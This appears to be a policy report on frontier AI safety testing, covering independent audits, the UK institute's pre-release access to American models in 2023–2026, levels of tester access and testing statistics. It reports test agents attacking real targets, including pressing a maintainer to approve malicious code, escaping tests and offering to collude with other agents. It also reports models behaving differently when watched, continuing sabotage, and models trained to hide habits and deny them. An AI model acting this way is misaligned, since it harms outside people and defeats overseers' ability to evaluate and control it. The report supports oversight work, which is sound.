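Illinois takes a different approach by requiring private testing by law. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. A company may be able to replace an auditor it dislikes, but the law still requires it to have one.

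Financial auditing shows what can go wrong with such a duty. Companies must have their accounts audited, but they usually choose and pay the auditor, which wants to keep their business. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed the company's losses. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to their audit clients and set up a board to inspect auditors. An AI audit firm that also helped a developer sell its models would have a similar conflict of interest.

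Auditors also need standards to audit against. Accountants have detailed ones, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She added that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, since a weaker model with better tools may outperform a stronger one. Two competent auditors could therefore test the same product and disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to describe its pilot. The standard makes it easier to judge an assessor's independence, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be.

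An annual audit is also slow for an industry that releases several models a year. It suits things that change gradually, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures, keeps proper records and investigates incidents, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a new model can design a pathogen.

### What would remain for a national institute

Classified knowledge is the hardest thing for private testers to replace. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, so expertise in dangerous science exists outside government. But a nonprofit will not normally have the secret intelligence that government testers can draw on. Governments could give some private staff security clearances, but officials would then decide who could do the work and what they could publish. This would reduce the testers' independence, which is a reason to use them in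 the first place.

Testing can be divided fairly well by whose secrets it requires. A national institute is better placed to test models for help with weapons and for hacking that threatens the state, because those tests need government secrets. Finding misaligned behaviour, weak monitoring and careless procedures depends mainly on company secrets, which an embedded assessor can see. OpenAI's first assessments already concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

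The assessors do not ask to replace public oversight. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of accountability, and METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. An institute could inspect private assessors, compare their methods, repeat a sample of their tests and receive their unredacted reports. Anthropic objected to giving Byrne's committee the missing passages on the grounds that they could help competitors. An institute that already keeps developers' secrets could read the passages without publishing them.

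## Whether voluntary access has held, 2023 to 2026

A national institute can use its classified knowledge only if developers keep giving it access to their models. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. AISI's experience since then is the best available evidence of how far a government can rely on such a promise.

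### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

The agreement reached at the Bletchley summit that November covered more countries and companies. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Sunak said that governments and companies would test new models before their release. The agreement was a political statement with few practical terms. It set no minimum time for a test and had no rule for what would happen if a company wanted to launch before the testers had finished.

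AISI ran its first test of an unreleased model within months. Its May 2024 progress report mentions tests on one frontier model before deployment but does not name the model. AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more later. The first results it published, that same month, came from models already available to the public.

Politico had reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not given AISI pre-release access to their newest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. This report is compatible with the more favourable account, because one company can hand over a model while others withhold theirs.

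Some of the delay was probably practical, because AISI had only just passed 30 technical researchers and developers had to work out how to let a government examine an unreleased product securely. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI access to models before release, which resolved the problem Politico described for at least those two companies.

### The first American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 29 August 2024. The companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, a more specific commitment than the Bletchley statement. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the UK's AISI.

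The British and American institutes ran the first tests jointly, examining an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December.

### Documented tests and their gaps

The table lists tests that the institutes or developers have described publicly, mostly in institute reports and system cards, which are the safety documents developers publish with new models. It also includes the one release that AISI is known to have missed.

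| Model | Government testers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model, early 2024 | AISI | Before deployment |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | AISI and the US centre | Before release, over a limited period |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | AISI and the US centre | Before release, over a limited period |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, first half of 2025 | AISI and the US centre | Before release |
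| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | AISI, on biological safeguards | From May 2025, two to three months before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Findings six days after the announcement; start date unclear |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | AISI | Unclear whether before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | AISI and the US government | Before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | US organisations only | AISI had no access before release |
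| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | Before launch |

Public accounts often omit how long testers had. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the US government, AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That figure combines all the testers, so it does not show how long AISI had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does give the time for a private tester, Apollo Research, which had three days.

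It can also be hard to tell whether a test took place before release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives 7 April as the date Anthropic announced the model. AISI may have started testing before or after that date, but either would count as testing before general release because Anthropic withheld the model from the public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the result for GPT-5.5, which is a useful measurement of the model's abilities but does not prove that AISI had access before release.

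The list is incomplete. AISI tested more than 30 systems in its first two years, but the table includes only seven from that period. Some of the others were already public when AISI tested them, including those in its first published results. AISI keeps its most sensitive findings out of public reports, and each developer decides what to put in its system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

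AISI may therefore have tested models that are not in the table. Developers' refusals to give access are probably the hardest to trace, because AISI has little reason to embarrass a developer whose next model it hopes to test. American tests have also become harder to follow because the White House testing framework is unpublished.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a model release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which retells a Financial Times report. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) adds that similar American organisations did get access, and that the decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

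The loss was serious but partial, because AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer after Anthropic released it to the public. TechSpot describes Mythos 5.1 as a version of the same underlying model. But AISI missed the chance to report problems before the launch. It also did not get Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions and so gives testers a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past the public version's safeguards.

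Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. The statement was about users in general and did not mention government testers, but it shows that the US government had some part in deciding who got the model. The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic.

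Two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested. The system card, dated 3 September, contains AISI's findings, and its change log does not list them as a later addition. Jones also reports the test. AISI published its own evaluation of the model on 28 September.

OpenAI gave AISI early access to Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach "critical", the highest level of cyber capability on its scale. In the same week, AISI did not get pre-launch access to Mythos 5.1, another leading developer's most capable hacking model.

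### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Politico's two unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official.

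The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, so people in both governments support the account. Neither company has confirmed it. Both refused to comment, and the White House did not reply.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The reason is less certain, because Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far.

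The senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their launches, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless American testers went first each time and finished early enough for AISI to do so.

Even a rule that only puts American testers first could prevent AISI from testing a model before release. If American officials kept a model for the full 30 days allowed by the executive order and the developer launched it the next day, AISI would get it at the same time as paying customers.

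It is also unclear which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were released on 22 September. The companies did not respond to questions about this before the article was published. If the link is correct, AISI did not have pre-release access to three more models, two of them from OpenAI, which had shared Astra.

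American officials might also have been cautious because AISI's own tests had not always stayed contained, although none of these accounts mentions this. During one test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). On 1 October AISI published an update on how it had tightened the security of its evaluations and what work remained. But OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test in July. Such incidents are a good reason to set stricter conditions for all testers, including the developers, rather than to exclude only the British.

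### The reported reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, cites The Telegraph as its only source for the news. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal is therefore less well supported than the original request, which a British official confirmed to a second news organisation.

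*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's account that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. If so, British diplomacy achieved something AISI could not have achieved with the developers alone, and AISI's access depended on a minister's ability to persuade a foreign government.

The two retellings differ on what the White House restored. Reuters reports that American developers can share models with AISI early without getting into trouble with the administration. The companies could still decline. Butcher writes that the administration reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That would be a stronger result, but the White House could not achieve it just by dropping an objection, because the developers would still have to hand over the models.

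The often-quoted 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Nobody has published the date of the request or of its withdrawal, so AISI may have been without early access for more than 17 days. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

The dates also cast doubt on Butcher's claim that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. Any test before the launch on 1 September would have had to take place in August. Anthropic might have received an earlier request that nobody reported, or it might have held the model back in anticipation of what Washington wanted. The public evidence does not show which.

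### Whether AISI tested the next releases

Neither Reuters nor Butcher names a model that AISI received after the reversal. In late October, XenoSpectrum reported that both AISI and Anthropic had found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either AISI or Anthropic thought the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested. The comparison suggests that AISI had some access to newer models by then, but not necessarily before release, since anyone can test a model that is on sale.

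There is indirect evidence that early access returned. Constantin reported in December that British officials feared a new regulator might cause AISI to lose its early access to American models, a fear they would be unlikely to have if AISI had already lost it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned in November that AISI could no longer count on such access, which is also consistent with access having returned. A system card describing an AISI test before an October or November launch would be much better evidence than either.

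### Goodwill or an ally's consent

In early 2024, the obstacle was between AISI and the companies. The companies had made a vague promise, AISI was still building its team, and no foreign government is known to have objected. Goodwill was enough to solve that problem. Once the companies and the institutes agreed on how to work together, early tests became fairly regular. One company had never missed a test before Mythos 5.1, so it clearly had not been looking for excuses to avoid them.

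By September 2026, a developer's willingness to give access was no longer enough to secure it. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which, taken literally, included AISI's British staff. On 26 June, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

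A company with that experience would think carefully before sending its next Mythos model to a foreign government without asking the US government first. Anthropic had already said that it worked with the US government on the June release of Mythos 5, which went to a small group of users. Anthropic has not commented on the September request, so we cannot know whether it wanted to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI but felt unable to, or chose not to.

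In the case of this request, the American government clearly withdrew its consent first. If the developers complied, their goodwill then failed too, though in a weaker sense, because no known law required them to comply. It would be unfair to call this bad faith. Only three months earlier, the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, and AISI had no comparable power to counter that pressure.

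OpenAI's decision to share Astra is some evidence that developers still valued AISI's work, but it does not show that they would defy their own government to keep working with AISI. AISI's agreements with companies do not bind the governments that can put pressure on those companies.

### What a British access law could have prevented

An access law would have been most useful in 2024. It would have replaced the open-ended promise made at Bletchley with a duty that had a deadline, so companies would have had to settle the practical arrangements sooner. AISI would still have needed enough staff and secure systems to use the access. The law would have been easiest to apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

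Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because Anthropic at first offered it only to American organisations, so a duty that covered only products on sale in Britain would have missed it. Parliament could instead apply the duty to the underlying model whenever any version of it is on the British market. The British release of Fable 5.1, which has public safeguards, would then have required Anthropic to let AISI examine the less restricted Mythos 5.1 as well.

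The law might also have helped against the September request. A developer could have told the White House that it was legally required to give AISI the model before a British launch. American officials would then have had to finish their review in time, let the two institutes test in parallel, or accept a delay in a market that matters to an American company. They might still have insisted, but they reportedly gave way within weeks when a minister lobbied them, so a statute might well have persuaded them too.

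A British access law could not have given AISI's testers access to the model against a formal American order. If Parliament had passed such a law before June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both it and a directive to keep foreigners away from the model. Anthropic would probably have withheld the model from Britain altogether. The law could still have kept an untested model off the British market.

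Parliament could at least make refusals public by requiring AISI to publish, for each major release, whether it had access beforehand and for how long. AISI could still keep its findings secret where necessary. In September the public learned of the refusal over Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, about a week after the launch. A disclosure rule would not have given AISI access to the model, but MPs could have asked Anthropic and the government for an explanation on the day of release.

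To protect AISI from another American order, Britain would need a commitment from Washington, such as a written exemption for AISI's staff from future restrictions on foreign access. The October reversal, as The Straits Times and Butcher describe it, includes no such commitment. A later administration, or the same one after another alarming model, could make the request again.

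## How much access a useful pre-release test needs

A promise of early access is of little use until the developer and the testers agree on what it includes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap by setting out the kinds of access a tester could have, with the benefits and risks of each. It classes access to a version of the model without safeguards as black-box access, because the tester cannot see the model's internal calculations, although this gives a tester far more than a customer gets.

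### Black-box queries

A tester with black-box access can learn how a model responds to users' requests. This is the least burdensome kind of access for the developer, but it still carries risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or to train a cheaper imitation of the model.

Black-box access was also the first kind that developers granted. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had mainly relied on this kind of access up to January 2024. The main weakness of black-box access is that a refusal is ambiguous. If a model will not explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

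### Versions without safeguards

Testing a version without safeguards removes most of that ambiguity, and AISI's universal jailbreaks suggest that someone will eventually get past the public version's safeguards. A developer can also switch off one layer of safeguards at a time, as OpenAI did for AISI in 2025, so that testers learn which layer is providing the protection.

A tester given a model with reduced safeguards has a more dangerous tool than any customer has. A dishonest tester could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could let somebody steal the login details. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given AISI such models despite these risks. For tests of hacking and weapons, such access is probably the most valuable step beyond black-box access.

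### Reasoning records

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide these steps from customers. Seeing them helps a tester work out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill, declined to help, or made a slip that a second attempt would correct. The steps can also reveal things that don't appear in the answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that models may behave differently when tested, which makes good results a weaker basis for policy.

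Developers guard the records of a model's raw reasoning because a competitor could train its own model on them. Four companies still let METR read these records for their internal models in early 2026. Testers should treat the records as clues, because a model's explanation of a decision does not always match the process that produced it.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. It lets a tester search for abilities that safety training has hidden, and measure how easily a customer or someone who stole the model could restore them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety training.

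Testers who can fine-tune a model may also be able to estimate how well it will resist prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of 11 attacks on 8 methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge and on 9 models with safety training. Some attacks changed the model itself, as fine-tuning does, and others changed only the prompt. The success of some model-changing attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back.

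AISI has used this approach on open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. With closed models, the developer has to provide computing power and often engineers, and a leaked method for removing the safeguards would help attackers. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for some of its models, including GPT-3.5. The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 of their work with AISI do not mention fine-tuning.

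### Internal documents

Testers can use documents about training data, earlier tests and known weaknesses to decide where to look. If the developer has already spent weeks testing for chemical weapons risks, an institute with five days may do better to study something else. Testers can also use the documents to check a company's claims, for example whether a finding of low danger came only from tests with the safeguards switched on.

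Developers' internal documents contain methods that a competitor could copy and weaknesses that an attacker could use. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. Developers have differed widely in how much they share. Anthropic gave government testers documents on the design of its safeguards, whereas OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

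Documents are a poor substitute for access to the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the events to see whether it would do the same again.

### Weights

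A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A tester who can run programs on the weights can read the model's activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer. The tester can also calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, which makes finding a successful attack much more efficient than guessing.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but a tester with access to the activations could check whether the model internally represents the user's politics. If it does not, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than neutral answers would be.

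Testers do not need their own copy of the weights, which a thief could use to run the model without safeguards indefinitely. They can send their programs to the developer's servers and receive the results, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Remote access still needs careful design, because even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its size and structure.

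Developers have granted very little access at this level. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often could not examine activations or weights. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is a recent exception.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Such tests can prove that a failure exists, but they can't rule out failures on untested inputs without further assumptions about those inputs.

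*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argues that the results of black-box tests reflect how the system will actually behave and do not depend on how the model works inside, and that such tests carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They leave open how much a tester gains from each further level of access, which researchers have since tried to measure.

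Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the habit. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. In this tool, a second AI model wrote varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

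Tools that read or changed the models' internal calculations did less well. They raised the average success rate on the easier models from about 40 to 47 per cent, but did not help on some harder ones. One tool, which tried to steer the models towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent could ignore or misread good evidence from a tool.

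This seriously challenges the idea that deeper access is always better. But the hidden habits were artificial, and habits that arise during normal training may be harder to find. The winning tool also required giving the model raw text without the usual chat format, which commercial chatbots generally do not allow. An institute with only a customer's account could not have used it, even though the researchers classify it as black-box.

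Goyal and colleagues measured access against two other things a tester needs, data and computing power. They trained small programs to carry out three kinds of audit:

- For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger program helped far more than access to the model's internals.
- For catching a developer who secretly returns the answer to a different question, the model's yes-or-no output alone was useless, however many queries the auditor made. Detection improved only with deeper access.
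- For detecting lies by language models, one layer of internal data provided nearly all the benefit.

Lie detection scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no internal data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.92 with 100 conversations and a single internal layer, and 0.98 with all 3,000 conversations and that layer. A company that refuses to open the whole model could therefore still give testers most of what they need for this task.

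The programs are less useful to a tester who does not know what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they learned features specific to one kind of lie. Internal evidence also needs checking before it goes into an official report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that even readable output from such tools needs validation, and studies reports that rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

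Casper and colleagues were right that a customer's access is too limited for a serious test, but the later experiments are evidence against asking for the weights every time. For most tests of weapons and hacking capabilities, an institute would gain more from a version of the model without safeguards, access to its reasoning, the relevant documents and enough computing power. Internal access matters most when the tester suspects that the model or the company may be giving misleading answers.

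### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint British and American test, of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, mostly measured what the model could do. It covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks to find and fix faults in their own software, then ran the full set.

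In the hacking tests, the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it in an isolated environment, and the model used the result to choose its next step. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Hacking test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 29 tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
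| AISI, 14 tasks for an apprentice in cybersecurity | 36% | 29% |
| US institute, 40 public competition challenges | 32.5% | 35% |

These differences are small. On 14 tasks, 36 per cent is five successes and 29 per cent is four, so the two models differ by a single task. In biology, the American testers used five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The model fell well short of human experts on three sets, roughly matched them at reading tables, and slightly beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. AISI did not publish its own biology results.

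The institutes warned that users would probably find better ways to use the model and bypass its safeguards than the institutes had found in a limited period. They had also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. Such a test can give an early estimate of a model's abilities but cannot establish their upper limit.

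### The July 2026 test with safeguards off

Less than two years later, the tasks were far harder. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete a 32-step simulated attack designed by the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

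AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a test that used deeper access. In July AISI ran seven models through two simulated networks a total of 122 times. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and let the agents use the live internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The test of Mythos 5 was not pre-release, because Anthropic had already launched the model, but AISI describes such settings as common in frontier evaluations.

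In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code approved, but a human maintainer refused it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

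These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do such things in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood their targets were real.

The incident does show that deeper access can cause harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. A private tester, Irregular, had a similar accident. A fictional target in one of its exercises shared a name with a real website, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) responded by promising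 to review how it assesses testers' requests for lowered safeguards and internet access.

Developers therefore have stronger reasons for caution than they had in 2024. But the dangerous behaviour appeared in a test, where people could study it, and AISI can reduce the risk without giving up deeper access. It is adding finer controls on internet use, as well as monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

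### How many trials a rare failure needs

Even with the right access, testers may need thousands of trials to catch a rare failure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it behaves well in a single trial is 0.999, and the chance that it behaves well in all of n trials is 0.999^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

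1 − 0.999^n

If a behaviour appears in one of every 1,000 independent trials on average, testers need 2,995 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999^n is 0.05 or less. If each trial takes two hours and 50 run at the same time, the test takes 60 rounds, or five days around the clock.

| How often the model fails | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time, 50 at once, two hours each |
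|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 days |

At this pace, Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra would allow 1,800 trials, which would have about an 83 per cent chance of catching the one-in-1,000 failure. A clean result after the full five days would only suggest that the failure is rarer than about one in 1,000. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could still fail on hundreds of them.

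Real trials are rarely independent, because testers often write a few dozen scenarios and repeat each one many times. A test might run 60 scenarios 50 times each, for 3,000 trials in total. If one scenario in 1,000 always triggers the failure and the others never do, the repeats add nothing. The chance of finding the failure is then 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would give.

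Trials can also affect one another. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left on GitHub. Those runs were not independent, even though each started separately.

Testers can also overlook failures. An agent may produce hundreds of pages of records in two hours, and another AI model often reads them first. If the readers miss half the failures, the five-day test needs 5,990 trials and takes ten days.

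The calculation also assumes that the test is a fair sample of real use. This is roughly reasonable for accidents, if the scenarios resemble customers' work, but not for deliberate misuse, because attackers refine whatever nearly worked instead of sending random requests. A specialist may therefore need only an afternoon to find a jailbreak that would never turn up in 2,995 ordinary trials.

AISI has released a tool, optstop, that can save some testing time by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough. The tool cannot supply scenarios that nobody thought to write. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

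### Time pressure

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, close to the 30 days the American executive order allows. Developers have often given evaluators much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on tests they already have. They can find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or rerun trials that went wrong. An institute can prepare its software, legal agreements and secure computers beforehand, so it can spend the whole period testing the model. This preparation helps least with abilities that nobody expected, even though good tests matter most for those abilities.

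Testers with deeper access may also need more time. Fine-tuning a large model requires carefully chosen settings, which the developer may have spent weeks or months finding. Testers can start at once if the developer shares those settings, but if it only gives them permission to fine-tune, they may need a week to get a usable result.

### Model changes after testing

The drawback of a longer test is that the developer keeps working on the model in the meantime. The model may change substantially in 20 business days, and the testers may then report on a version that nobody will use.

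In their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had an early version that made mistakes when it used software tools and formatted its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover from these mistakes. It then solved 45 per cent of the American hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's easiest tasks, it scored 79 per cent, against 90 per cent for the best comparison model. The institutes could not tell how much of that shortfall came from faults that OpenAI might fix before release. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.

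After launch, a developer may still retrain a filter, give the model new tools or let it work longer on each task, and any of these changes can make an old test result misleading. The developer could list every change since the tested version, and the institute could rerun a short, fixed set of tasks on the version that customers will get, without repeating the full test each time. If the scores changed noticeably, the institute would have a reason to ask for more testing time.

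Testing after release can also find what the first round missed. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, AISI published a new evaluation of it. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but customers were using the model before they could read the finding.

### Internal deployment

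Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or help train the next model, and it may have access to valuable systems. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment.

GPT-6 Astra had dangerous abilities before its launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

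AISI has begun to test for this kind of risk. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Two of the models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, were pre-release versions that Anthropic supplied. In one set of tests, the models did safety research and had opportunities to sabotage it. In the other, each model took over work in which sabotage had already begun, and the researchers checked whether the model would continue the sabotage.

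Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging the work unprompted, but the Institute for Security and Technology calls its behaviour in the second set significantly different and troubling. A model that behaves well from a clean start may still continue harmful work begun by another agent or in an earlier session. A company that runs many agents together would want to know this before letting them share tasks.

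A company may use a model internally before releasing it. To cover that use, the first test would have to happen before employees gave the model broad access to the company's systems. Testers could examine unfinished versions from several points in training, a form of access that Charnock and colleagues list. These tests could be short and focus on hacking, sabotage and attempts to escape. Testing for jailbreaks of the public safeguards could wait until those safeguards exist.

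Early testing would require the developer to tell the institute about models it has not announced and may never sell, which is a larger commercial secret than a launch date. The institute would also need to know how the company uses the model, including which systems the model can reach and who reviews its work. This matters because the same model is much less dangerous in a sealed test environment than with permission to change the code that trains its successor.

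## Whether the institutes can be independent of developers

An institute that knows how a company uses its unannounced models has to keep the company's secrets and stay on reasonable terms with it. Few people would call such an institute either fully independent or fully dependent, so it helps to ask narrower questions that an outsider could check:

- **Who chooses the tests?** An independent institute can look where the company would rather it did not.
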